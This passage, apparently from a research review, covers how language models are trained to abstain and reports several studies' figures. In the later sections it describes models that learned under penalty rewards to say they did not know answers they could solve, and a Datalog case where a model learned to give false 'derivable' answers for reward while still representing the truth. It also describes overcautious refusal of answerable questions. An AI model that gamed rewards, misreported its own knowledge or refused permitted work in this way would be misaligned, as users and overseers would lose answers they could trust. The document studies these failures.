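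If real models are like this, a developer who trains on correctness mostly gets a model that follows its confidence, and the choice between the two targets matters less than it seems. Such a model would still state its misconceptions, though it would also be more honest than one that matched its labels exactly. But real models are probably not quite like this. Cacioli's best classifier, which was trained on correctness labels, did considerably better than token entropy, so the activations seem to contain some information about correctness that token entropy misses.

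Later comparisons are also less favourable to R-Tuning-U. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, retrained both versions on ParaRel with newer models. They scored each model on how well it kept its right answers and declined the questions it used to get wrong. On ParaRel, R-Tuning scored 79.0 to R-Tuning-U's 75.2 with Llama3-8B-Instruct, and 82.7 to 70.1 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On three other datasets, each version won three of the six comparisons. Correctness labels may have taught the models something specific to ParaRel questions that did not consistently help on other datasets.

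Long answers cause another problem for R-Tuning-U, which treats two wordings of the same answer as disagreement and so trains the model to decline questions on which its answers agree. Tjandra and colleagues measured how far each model was from answering every question correctly, where 0 is perfect and both errors and missing answers add to the distance. When the models had to answer in full sentences, R-Tuning-U scored 0.521, worse than R-Tuning (0.399) and the untrained model (0.380). Grouping the answers by meaning reduced the distance to 0.364.

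### A label-free method against a labelled one

*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) tests confidence labels more strictly by using a method with no access to the reference answers. The experiment used six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 700 short factual questions for training and 700 for testing. The two sets of questions had no people, places or other entities in common.

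Their confidence score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer:

s(q) = (1/m) × Σ log p(tᵢ),

where m is the number of tokens in the answer to question q, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the i-th token after the question and the tokens before it. Asaria and colleagues computed the score once, before any training. For the lowest-scoring questions, the target was "I'm not sure." For the rest, it was whatever the model had answered, right or wrong.

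The labelled baseline used the same questions, targets and fine-tuning method, but assigned the target "I'm not sure" to the questions that the untrained model had answered wrongly. For each model, Asaria and colleagues set the confidence cut-off so that the label-free version would answer about as many test questions as the labelled one. A separate model, Gemma 2 27B, judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that were wrong, and its last column gives the percentage of questions the label-free version answered.

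| Model | Untrained | Correctness labels | Confidence only | Answered (confidence only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 21.1 | 17.1 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9 | 31.6 | 28.6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19 |

The label-free version had the lower error rate for five of the six models, but the confidence intervals overlapped in every case, and Asaria and colleagues claim only that they detected no difference. Fine-tuning the models on all their own answers, with no abstention, left the error rates roughly unchanged, so the improvement came from declining questions.

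The improvement came with a large drop in correct answers. When the untrained Llama-3.1-8B answered all 700 questions, it got about 390 right and 310 wrong. The label-free version got about 220 right and 45 wrong.

Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none, especially with so few answers. Qwen3-1.7B answered only about 56 questions, so a few more or fewer errors would have moved its rate by several points. The versions were also only loosely matched on how many questions they answered. Those trained on correctness labels answered between roughly 15% and 50%, so the two smaller Qwen models must have answered noticeably more with those labels than the 8% and 9% they answered with confidence labels. Answering fewer questions usually leaves the easier ones, which favours confidence labels, as Asaria and colleagues acknowledge. They also trained each version only once,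 so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

The main reported weakness, which is predictable when confidence is the target, is that the confidence score failed to flag many wrong answers. These unflagged errors made up 36% of all items. That figure must come from a more permissive cut-off than the one used in the table, where no model answered more than 38% of the questions or got as many as 36% wrong. When a training question had an unflagged error, the target text was the false answer, so the method left the model's misconception in place and trained the model to repeat it.

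### Confidence first, correctness second

The two kinds of label can also be combined. EliCal, short for Elicitation-Then-Calibration, is a method from Ni and colleagues that trains a model to produce a confidence score before it answers. The original model stays frozen, and the training adjusts only a small set of added weights and an output that turns the model's internal state into a number. It has two stages:

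1. *Elicitation.* For each of more than 560,000 questions, the model gives one main answer and 20 sampled ones. The target score is the share of samples that agree in meaning with the main answer.
2. *Calibration.* For 1,000 questions with reference answers, about 0.18% of the total, the target score is the share of samples that are *correct*.

The target is the model's own confidence in the first stage, but in the second it depends on which answer is correct. If a model gives the same false answer in every sample, its target is 1 in the first stage and 0 in the second. For the bridge, the target is 0.3 in the first stage. In the second, it stays at 0.3 if 1931 is right and drops to 0.1 if the right year is one of the other seven.

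Ni and colleagues compared EliCal with each of its stages alone. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The averages cover five datasets that supplied training questions and five that did not.

| Training | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Average, familiar datasets | Average, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation only | 0.862 | 0.544 | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| 1,000 correctness labels only | 0.688 | 0.762 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
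| EliCal, 1,000 labels | 0.875 | 0.821 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| More than 560,000 correctness labels only | 0.890 | 0.840 | 0.862 | 0.858 |

With 1,000 labels, EliCal came within 2% of the result obtained with more than 560,000 labels. The scores on the familiar datasets may be slightly too high, because Ni and colleagues used those test questions to choose which version of each trained model to keep, but the gain was just as large on the new datasets.

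On TriviaQA, the correctness labels added almost nothing, because agreement already separated right answers from wrong ones well. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where agreement was barely better than chance, the labels raised the AUROC by 0.28. This counts against the idea that a model can detect only its own confidence, at least if confidence means agreement. Perhaps the labels teach the model which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, even when it answers them consistently.

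Whether the second stage makes the model more honest depends on what the score is supposed to represent. Ni and colleagues define honesty alignment as a match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so by their definition a misconception should get a low score. If the score is instead meant to represent how firmly the model holds its answer, the model is honest after the first stage, and the second teaches it to understate its confidence. The low score could still be sincere if the model has learned that it is unreliable on the topic, just as a person who has learned that she misremembers dates may doubt a date that comes to mind every time. But a score of 0.2 doesn't show whether the model wavers between answers or has one firm answer on a topic where it is unreliable.

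### Who sets the cut-off

Someone has to choose the confidence cut-off below which a model declines to answer, and that choice can't be read from the model's state. An answer with an agreement of 0.6 is well worth giving in a pub quiz, but if the question is about a drug dose, most people would rather hear "I don't know" because an error could do much more harm. A cut-off fixed during training applies the same tolerance for risk to every later user.

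Developers have set the confidence threshold in different ways. R-Tuning-U labels the most uncertain half of the training questions "unsure", whatever the model's level of doubt. A model that was nearly certain of every answer would still be trained to call itself unsure about half of them, and adding easier questions to the set could change a question's label from "sure" to "unsure" even if the model's answers to it stayed the same. An and Xu require at least five of ten answers to agree. This criterion depends only on the model's answers to the question, though the choice of five is arbitrary.

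Other cut-offs do depend on correctness. Tjandra and colleagues call theirs "user-defined", but in their main tests they trained models at nine cut-offs and picked the one that scored best on 500 questions with known answers. Asaria and colleagues matched theirs to a baseline built from correctness labels. Ni and colleagues used the correct answers to a fifth of each test set to choose the cut-off that turns EliCal's scores into yes-or-no predictions. A developer who wants a particular error rate will find it hard to avoid using some reference answers, because an agreement of 0.6 doesn't mean that the answer has a 60% chance of being right. The developer can still label individual questions without reference answers, but needs some to know how much risk the cut-off allows.

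Answers worded to match the model's degree of doubt (faithful uncertainty) would leave more of this choice to the user.

A measurement of a model's confidence may also change once the model is trained on it. An and Xu rewarded a model for saying "sure" when its sampled answers agreed and "unsure" when they didn't. They did not reward accuracy. The model ended up abstaining on almost every question, apparently because giving low-confidence wrong answers had become an easy way to earn the reward.

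## What rewards for correct answers teach a model to decline

Unlike An and Xu, other developers reward a model for answering correctly. The model writes several responses to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The developer doesn't have to write target responses or decide in advance which questions the model can answer, because the grader scores whatever the model currently writes.

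The usual scheme gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtracts a penalty λ for a wrong answer. This scheme targets correctness, since the grader compares each answer with a reference. But a model can only learn to decline questions where it can predict that answering would score badly.

### The break-even point

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected score is

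p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p).

Abstention scores 0, so answering pays when this is positive, which means when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model scores higher on average by answering than by declining if its answer is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 4, the chance of being right must exceed 80%, and with a penalty of 9, it must exceed 90%. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input.

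Without a penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and colleagues, most training and testing has no such penalty, and this is why models guess, as students do in exams that don't deduct marks for errors. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it abstains.

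Kalai and colleagues also wrote an instruction that includes the rule in the question itself. Under this instruction, the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. When λ equals that penalty, the break-even chance is t.

Telling a model that wrong answers will be penalized seems to have little effect if the model was not trained with a penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, even when declining every question would have scored better.

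### What the model has to go on

In the invented test of 1,000 questions, the model is right on 500 of its 600 confident answers (83%) and on 80 of its 400 unsure ones (20%). If it can only separate confident answers from unsure ones, it has three sensible policies. The table gives the total score for each.

| Penalty (λ) | Answer all 1,000 | Answer only the 600 confident ones | Decline all |
|---|---|---|---|
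| 0 | 580 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 475 | 475 | 0 |
| 1 | 160 | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | −1,520 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −3,620 | −500 | 0 |

At any penalty between 0.25 and 5, the best policy is to answer the 600 confident questions and decline the rest. The points from the 500 known facts outweigh the losses on the 100 misconceptions. The confidence target specifies this same policy, and correctness labels also favoured it when the model could rely only on its confidence. A model that followed the correctness target perfectly would score 580 at every penalty, but it would need information that this model doesn't have.

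On the training questions, a model can learn more than this. If one of its sampled responses contains the right answer, the reward makes that answer more likely, which can correct a misconception. But a firmly held misconception may go uncorrected. Many developers use GRPO, which scores each response relative to the average for the same question. If a model says in every sample that there is a seahorse emoji, every response gets the same penalty, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing directly from that question.

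Now suppose the model can also detect a clue that it may be wrong, such as a topic where its misconceptions cluster, like which emoji exist. Say the clue marks 80 of the 100 misconceptions and 20 of the 500 known facts. Answering the 100 marked questions at a penalty of 1 would earn 20 points and lose 80, so the model learns to decline them. It still answers the other 500 confident questions and gets 480 right. Its score rises from 400 to 460, and its error rate on the questions it answers falls from 17% to 4%.

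With the clue, the correctness reward and the confidence target give different results. Under the correctness reward, the model now declines 100 questions that it would answer consistently, including 20 that it would get right. How much this happens in practice depends on whether real models have such clues and learn from the reward to use them.

### Which questions trained models decline

Mohamadi and colleagues call their version of the three-way reward *Reinforced Hesitation*. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and gave each copy a different penalty for wrong answers. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, and abstentions rose from almost none to 34.4%.

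A model can also reduce its errors by declining at random, so Mohamadi and colleagues checked how the copy trained without a penalty did on the problems that each of the other copies declined. They counted a problem as declined if a copy abstained in at least half of 16 attempts.

| Penalty (λ) | Break-even chance | Problems declined, of 2,538 | Zero-penalty copy right on these |
|---|---|---|---|
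| 1 | 50% | 154 | 33.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 200 | 41.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 321 | 54.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 878 | 75.2% |

The zero-penalty copy was right 88.5% of the time overall, so the other copies did not decline at random. In each row its accuracy is also below the break-even chance, as Chow's rule requires for the group as a whole. But a group whose average is below break-even can still include problems that the model would almost always have solved. In a parallel experiment with logic puzzles, the zero-penalty copy solved one puzzle on every attempt. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 declined the same puzzle 71.9% of the time, although it never answered it wrongly.

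The models' written reasoning suggests that those trained with a penalty abstain when a puzzle seems hard. This evidence is suggestive at best, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives a model's answer. On one hard puzzle, the zero-penalty copy wrote that it was stuck and then gave a wrong answer. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 also reported difficulty, but then said "I don't know". In such cases, rewarding accuracy makes the reply more honest, because the model stops presenting a guess as a solution. Mohamadi and colleagues also found that abstentions read much the same whether or not a less cautious copy would have answered correctly. They explain that the model has no access to the truth and must go by how hard the problem seems.

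The choice of what to decline was less accurate on recall questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. A copy trained with zero penalty correctly answered 37.6% of the questions that the model trained with a penalty of 1 declined, compared with 50.1% of all questions. The gap is small partly because the model declined almost half the questions, which pulls the two figures together. But on a second medical test it declined fewer than a quarter, and the gap was still only 16.5 points, compared with 55 on MATH. One possible reason is that a model often runs into contradictions when a long calculation goes wrong, but may see no sign of trouble when it misremembers a fact.

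### A comparison with a confidence cut-off

TruthRL also uses the three-way reward, with λ set to 1. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained with TruthRL chooses what to decline any better than a simple confidence score would. The test covered three models and three sets of factual questions.

For each combination, they trained the model with TruthRL and counted how many questions it answered. They then had the untrained model answer every question and withheld its least confident answers until the same number remained. Finally, they computed the share of declined questions that the untrained model had got wrong. A higher share means fewer right answers were lost.

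The share averaged 59.5% with token probability as the confidence score and 84.6% with semantic entropy. TruthRL reached 84.3%. Its reward, which is based on the answer key, therefore picked out wrong answers about as well as semantic entropy, which measures agreement without using the key.

This is the expected result if the reward mostly teaches a model to follow its own confidence. It isn't proof, since two methods can have the same share while declining different questions. TruthRL might catch some misconceptions that semantic entropy misses and make other mistakes instead. But if it had taught the model to use a clue as good as the one in the invented test, it should have done much better than semantic entropy.

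TruthRL still made fewer errors than the untrained model with semantic entropy, because its training also improved the answers. The training corrected more answers than it made wrong, with an average net gain of about 5% of the questions TruthRL answered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained the model only to answer accurately, then used a classifier on its activations to decide which answers to withhold. The average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same number of answered questions, though TruthRL did better in 10 of the 27 comparisons.

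Separating the jobs also helps with honesty. When an outside filter withholds an answer, the developer can tell the user that the system rated the answer too unreliable to show, instead of having the model claim that it doesn't know.

### Letting the user set the penalty

A single penalty, like a cut-off fixed during training, sets one tolerance for error. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a single model that would adjust to different tolerances. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt using Kalai and colleagues' instruction, and penalized a wrong answer by t/(1 − t).

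The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the stated threshold t, and it often declined even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carried no penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar result on MATH. Varying the penalty in the prompt moved the abstention rate by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies.

Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence c with every answer, and applied the threshold afterwards. To find a suitable reward, they rescaled the three-way reward and averaged it over all thresholds. The result is

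reward = 2cv − c²,

where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2cq − c², which is highest when c = q. The model therefore does best by stating its actual chance of being right, as far as it can tell.

In the invented test, a model without the clue should state 83% confidence in each of its 600 confident answers, including the misconceptions. With the clue, it should state 20% for the 100 marked answers and 96% for the other 500. It could then answer "yes" about the seahorse emoji and add that this answer is probably wrong, which tells the user more than "I don't know" does.

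Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on mathematics problems. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the model declined its less confident answers, across all confidence thresholds. On a hard mathematics test, the improvement was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. The model was also about as well calibrated as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, although it had trained only on mathematics and got far fewer answers right. This result is harder to interpret, because a model that is usually wrong can be well calibrated by giving every answer low confidence.

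### When the penalty is too high

Chow's rule says what a model should do if it judges each question separately. Bottman and Oblomkov show that training can produce something much cruder. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using the three-way reward. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering everything breaks even at a penalty of

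λ* = 0.701 / 0.299 ≈ 2.34.

They trained for 100 steps at four penalties, with two runs each at the lowest and highest, and tested on 500 new problems.

| Penalty | Accuracy needed to break even | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × λ* (0.59) | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 × λ* (1.9) | 65% | 3% |
| 1.25 × λ* (2.9) | 75% | 6% |
| 4 × λ* (9.4) | 90% | at least 99% in both runs |

At the highest penalty, the model declined every problem that it had solved in all eight samples before training. If it had responded to each problem separately, it would have answered those and earned a point for each. Instead it behaved as if all the problems were alike, and answering them all at that penalty would lose an average of about 2.1 points per problem. At the low penalties, it made the opposite mistake and still answered most of the problems on which its success rate was below break-even.

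At 1.25 × λ*, the model kept answering because it improved. Its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed the required 75% within 40 steps. At 4 × λ*, accuracy also rose, to 80% in one run and 77% in the other, but the model stopped answering while its accuracy was still well below 90%. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improving and giving up. For other tasks, they found that a model can stay honest under a harsh reward if it first trains under a generous one. The same approach might work for abstention, with a mild penalty at first and a stricter one once the model has become more accurate.

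When a model's every response to a question is "I don't know", the reward does nothing to push it back toward answering, because all the responses score 0 and none is better than average. Developers usually add a second term, called a KL penalty, that discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, argue that the pull of this term can also fade once the model almost always abstains.

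When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% after about 80 steps, then fell to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up declining every puzzle. Their medical model declined more than 99% of questions at a penalty of 10, but that is easier to defend. At that penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if more than 91% of answers are right, and no version of the medical model was that accurate even on the questions it chose to answer.

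The GSM8K runs matter for honesty because they involve no misconceptions. The model had shown that it could solve the problems, but it learned to say that it didn't know the answers. A reward that checks only correctness had trained it to make false statements about itself. A developer can detect this with little compute by sampling the model several times on each problem before training and checking whether it later declines the problems it always solved.

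### A changed belief or a changed report

When a trained model says "I don't know" when asked whether a seahorse emoji exists, the training may have changed what it believes or only what it says. If it now wavers between "yes" and "no", or favours "no", its belief has changed. If it still favours "yes" and would act on it, only its report has changed, and the report is not honest. If it still leans towards "yes" but has learned that it is often wrong about emoji, its doubt is real and "I don't know" is close to honest. The reward doesn't distinguish these cases, because the model gives the same answer in each and gets 0 points.

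One test is to remove the option to abstain. If the model still says "yes" in nearly every sample, its preferred answer hasn't changed, though it may still doubt that answer. A better test for doubt is to give the model a task that depends on the answer without asking about it directly, such as adding the emoji to a message. If the model doubts that the emoji exists, it should check or warn the user. If it goes ahead without doing either, it has probably learned little more than a new reply to the direct question.

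Researchers can also look inside the model, as Bottman and Oblomkov did in a different setting, where they rewarded a model for making claims without proof. Given some facts and rules in Datalog, a simple logic language, the model had to say whether a goal could be derived from them. Answering "derivable" earned 0.6 points even without a valid proof, while "underivable" earned points only if the model also correctly listed everything that could be derived. When an honest attempt earned too few points on average, the model learned to answer "derivable" almost every time, although it had answered nearly all the underivable cases correctly before this training.

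Before the training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a classifier on the model's activations, to tell whether the goal is derivable. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had stopped giving honest answers. It still separated derivable from underivable cases very well (AUROC 0.92 to 0.99). They conclude that the models had stopped reporting the truth but still represented it.

The separation is good evidence for this, because a model that had come to treat every goal as derivable would be unlikely to keep the two kinds of case separate. But the probe's scores had also shifted, so at its original cut-off it classed between 55% and 98% of the underivable cases as derivable, in line with the model's false answers. A researcher who looked only at these classifications would have concluded that the model's belief had changed along with its report. The probe also shows only that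 the information is still in the model, not that the model would act on it.

Researchers could apply the same method to abstention by fitting a probe before training to separate the answers a model is confident in from those it is unsure of, then using it to score the questions the model newly declines. If the seahorse question still scored like a confident answer, the training would probably have changed only what the model reports. If its score had moved towards those of the unsure answers, the model might really doubt its answer, but the Datalog result shows that scores can also move with what the model reports. The emoji task would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that doubted its answer should be cautious there too.

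## Answers that are wrong and confidently held

A model that is sure of a wrong answer may have learned something false, may be repeating a common misconception, or may give the right answer in other settings. The user sees the same unhedged answer in each case, but the cause determines whether "I don't know" would misreport what the model believes, and whether training can teach the model to say it when it should.

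### False beliefs, common errors and lapses

A model can learn a false belief from text in which every sentence is true. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, gave each a birth city, an employer and four other details, and trained small models on error-free text about half of them. They made surnames correlate with certain details, much as names ending in "-kov" suggest a Russian birthplace, and varied the strength of the correlation. When it was stronger, confidence measures and classifiers on the models' activations were much worse at detecting false answers. A model that has learned such a pattern can be sure that someone was born in the wrong city, even though it never read that they were born there. The belief that a seahorse emoji exists may be an error of this sort, if models generalise from the sea creatures that do have one.

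People share some of these false beliefs, and TruthfulQA (Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, 2022) tests whether models repeat them. It gave an early example of models making errors because their training text contains them. It is less useful here because it scores whether an answer is true, not how confident the model is in it. A model may repeat a common error because it believes the error, or because the prompt leads it to write what people usually write.

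An error is a *lapse* if the model would give the right answer in another setting. The confident answer "hydrogen gas" to the child's question about hydrochloric acid was a lapse. Simhi and colleagues studied only lapses and explicitly excluded wrong answers that the model takes to be true. In another example, from *HACK*, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "polar bear" every time when asked plainly for Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt began with an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

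The model "believes" the answer is "polar bear" only in the sense that it gave this answer in all six attempts at the plain question, which describes its behaviour under one kind of prompt. In a confident lapse, the model's intrinsic confidence at that moment favours an answer that differs from this belief. *HACK* therefore classes lapses as dishonest, following the distinction in *Truthful AI*. That term sounds too harsh. The definition requires no intent to deceive, and a preamble about a school project gives the model no obvious reason to deceive anyone, so a lapse is probably closer to a slip of the tongue.

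### How often models lapse

*HACK* measured lapses in three steps, with questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and models that mostly had 7 to 9 billion parameters:

1. Ask each question six times in a plain format, and keep the ones the model gets right every time. These were about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one third of the others.
2. Ask them again after a preamble and collect the wrong answers. The preambles included instructions to be truthful, a hesitant user, ordinary requests for help, and a story about two students with deliberate typos.
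3. Measure the model's certainty in each wrong answer by token probability, by the gap between its two likeliest first tokens, or by semantic entropy. Count the answer as certain if it passes the cutoff that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

The models gave wrong answers to 3.7% to 13.9% of the questions they were able to answer correctly, depending on the model, the dataset and the preamble. Under the ordinary requests, they made 9% to 43% of these errors with high certainty.

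The second range is a share of errors, not of all answers. Mistral-7B got about 9.2% of the Natural Questions items it knew wrong under ordinary requests, and it was certain, as measured by token probability, in 39.6% of such errors. That is roughly three to four confident errors per 100 known questions. The same calculation for TriviaQA gives about one. These figures are rough because the two rates come from slightly different sets of prompts. A model therefore still gets most known questions right when the framing changes, but a service that answers millions of questions would produce many confident errors.

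Simhi and colleagues had found similar shares, 10% to 40%, using the child's preamble and the two students. They also compared Mistral-7B with the version tuned to follow instructions. About 20% of the base model's lapses had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. The lapses of Gemma-2-27B were at least as certain as those of the smaller 9B version.

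Confidence measurements are noisy, so some errors would land above any cutoff by chance. To test for this, Simhi and colleagues compared the questions that produced confident lapses under the two preambles. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions that produced a confident lapse under either preamble did so under both, compared with an overlap of 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. Some questions therefore produce confident lapses reliably, though most confident lapses depend on the particular preamble.

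An experiment in *HACK* also suggests that the right answer remains in the model during a lapse. It used *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it writes. The vector was the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of lapses, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had never got right. Steering supplies no new facts, so the higher rate for lapses suggests that the lapsing models still had right answers to recover.

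All these lapses came from preambles chosen to produce them, and the rates may be different for the prompts that real users write.

### Errors repeated in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked instead for errors that a model repeats every time. They had the model answer each question once with sampling randomness off and 15 times with it on. If all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing, they called the error *self-consistent*. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so the test can't distinguish a false belief from a lapse, but it needs no preamble to elicit the errors.

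In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased. Self-consistent errors, which stay the same across samples, remained about as common or became slightly more common.

Figures from Xu and colleagues support the same conclusion. On TriviaQA, Llama's error rate fell from 28.8% of all questions with 8 billion parameters to 17.4% with 70 billion, but strongly held errors, judged by agreement among samples, rose from 5.8% to 9.2%. Qwen's strongly held errors fell slightly, from 12.8% with 7 billion parameters to 10.4% with 72 billion. In both families, strongly held errors were a larger share of all errors in the larger model, and they were more than half of the larger Llama model's errors. If this continues, the choice of target will matter more as models improve, because the errors for which both targets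 require the same response will disappear first. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether four methods could detect the errors. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. The methods in the last two rows also use a second model.

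| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's own rating of its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on activations, tested on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Classifier on activations, tested on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Classifiers on two models, same dataset | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Classifiers on two models, other dataset | 0.92 | 0.83 |

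Semantic entropy falls below chance because Tan and colleagues selected only errors for which all the samples agreed. Some right answers have less agreement, so the errors look slightly more trustworthy than the right answers. The classifiers' results show that the activations contain some further information about correctness. The classifiers perform less well on a new dataset, so some of what they learned was probably specific to the kinds of question in the old one.

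The idea of using a second model came from the finding that two models seldom make the same error. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This suggests that most such errors are not common human misconceptions, since models trained on similar text should share those. However, the Llama model is also five times as large and may have learned more facts.

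The method gives the second model the first model's question and answer, trains a classifier on the second model's activations, and takes a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores. For Qwen2.5-7B's errors on SciQ, adding a 3B Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding a 70B Llama model raised it to 0.879. With a 72B model from Qwen's own family, the best weight for the first model's classifier was zero. The improvement therefore seems to come largely from the second model's knowledge, and is little evidence of whether the first model could have detected its own errors.

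### Refusal training on two kinds of error

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether a model can learn to decline its confident errors. The paper distinguishes errors by how the model arrives at them. Asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may write "Chicago" because the two names appear together so often. For Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned nothing, it may write "Portland". The paper calls the Obama error *associated* and the Johnston error *unassociated*.

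To sort real errors, researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata, a public database. They then blocked information from passing from the person's name to the position where the model writes its answer, and measured how far its predictions shifted. They classed an error as associated if the shift was larger than the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. The model answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

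Associated errors resemble right answers in nearly every respect that Cheang and colleagues measured. In both cases the model concentrates its probability on a few candidates, and token probability distinguished associated errors from right answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.49, compared with 0.86 for unassociated errors). Most associated errors therefore seem to be misconceptions, though one answer per question isn't enough to tell false beliefs from lapses. Associated errors are also more common for famous people. For people with the most-read Wikipedia pages, the model got 52% of the questions right, and 14% of its answers were associated errors. For those with the least-read pages, the figures were 5% and 1%.

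They then fine-tuned two copies of the model, one to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and the other to refuse 1,000 that had produced associated errors, using ten wordings of the refusal. They also trained each copy on 1,000 questions the model had answered correctly, with its original answers as targets, so that it would keep giving them. They tested both copies on 200 questions of each kind.

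| Training examples for refusal | Unassociated errors refused | Associated errors refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unassociated errors | 82% | 28% |
| 1,000 associated errors | 23.5% | 33% |

The copy trained on unassociated errors refused 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of the questions that the model had originally got right, so its refusals did not distinguish confident errors from correct answers. Training directly on associated errors raised their refusal rate by only five percentage points.

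Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's activations. When the model knows little about a person, little information about that person reaches the position where it writes the answer. The activations there mostly reflect the wording of the question, so they are similar across unassociated errors. In a late layer, their average similarity was about 0.5, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The model can learn to refuse whenever its activations resemble these, and the rule carries over to new people.

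When the model makes an associated error, its activations carry a lot of information about the person. They differ from person to person, with an average similarity of about 0.2, and are mixed in with the activations for right answers, which are just as varied. A set of 1,000 such examples therefore has no shared pattern for the model to learn, and what it learns about one person helps little with the next.

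As a rough estimate, suppose the refusal rates of the copy trained on unassociated errors hold for all 12,293 questions and its other answers stay the same. It would give about 2,470 right answers and 2,340 wrong ones, so about half its answers would be right, up from 29%. Users would see fewer errors, but the share that are associated, and so confidently held, would rise from 16% to 43%.

The experiment's fine-tuning was brief and adjusted only a small set of added weights, and its questions covered only four facts about people. A classifier on the activations separated associated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.69, weak but better than chance. Tan and colleagues' classifiers did better on self-consistent errors, possibly because trivia and science questions vary more, which lets a classifier learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. A model trained for longer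 on more varied questions might therefore refuse to answer more of the questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong.

### What each target does with these errors

A confidence target leaves a misconception in place and trains the model to repeat it. Because fine-tuning raises the probability of the target text, it would probably also make the model more confident in the error, but none of the studies described here tested this. A developer could test it by comparing the probability the model gives to known false answers before and after training.

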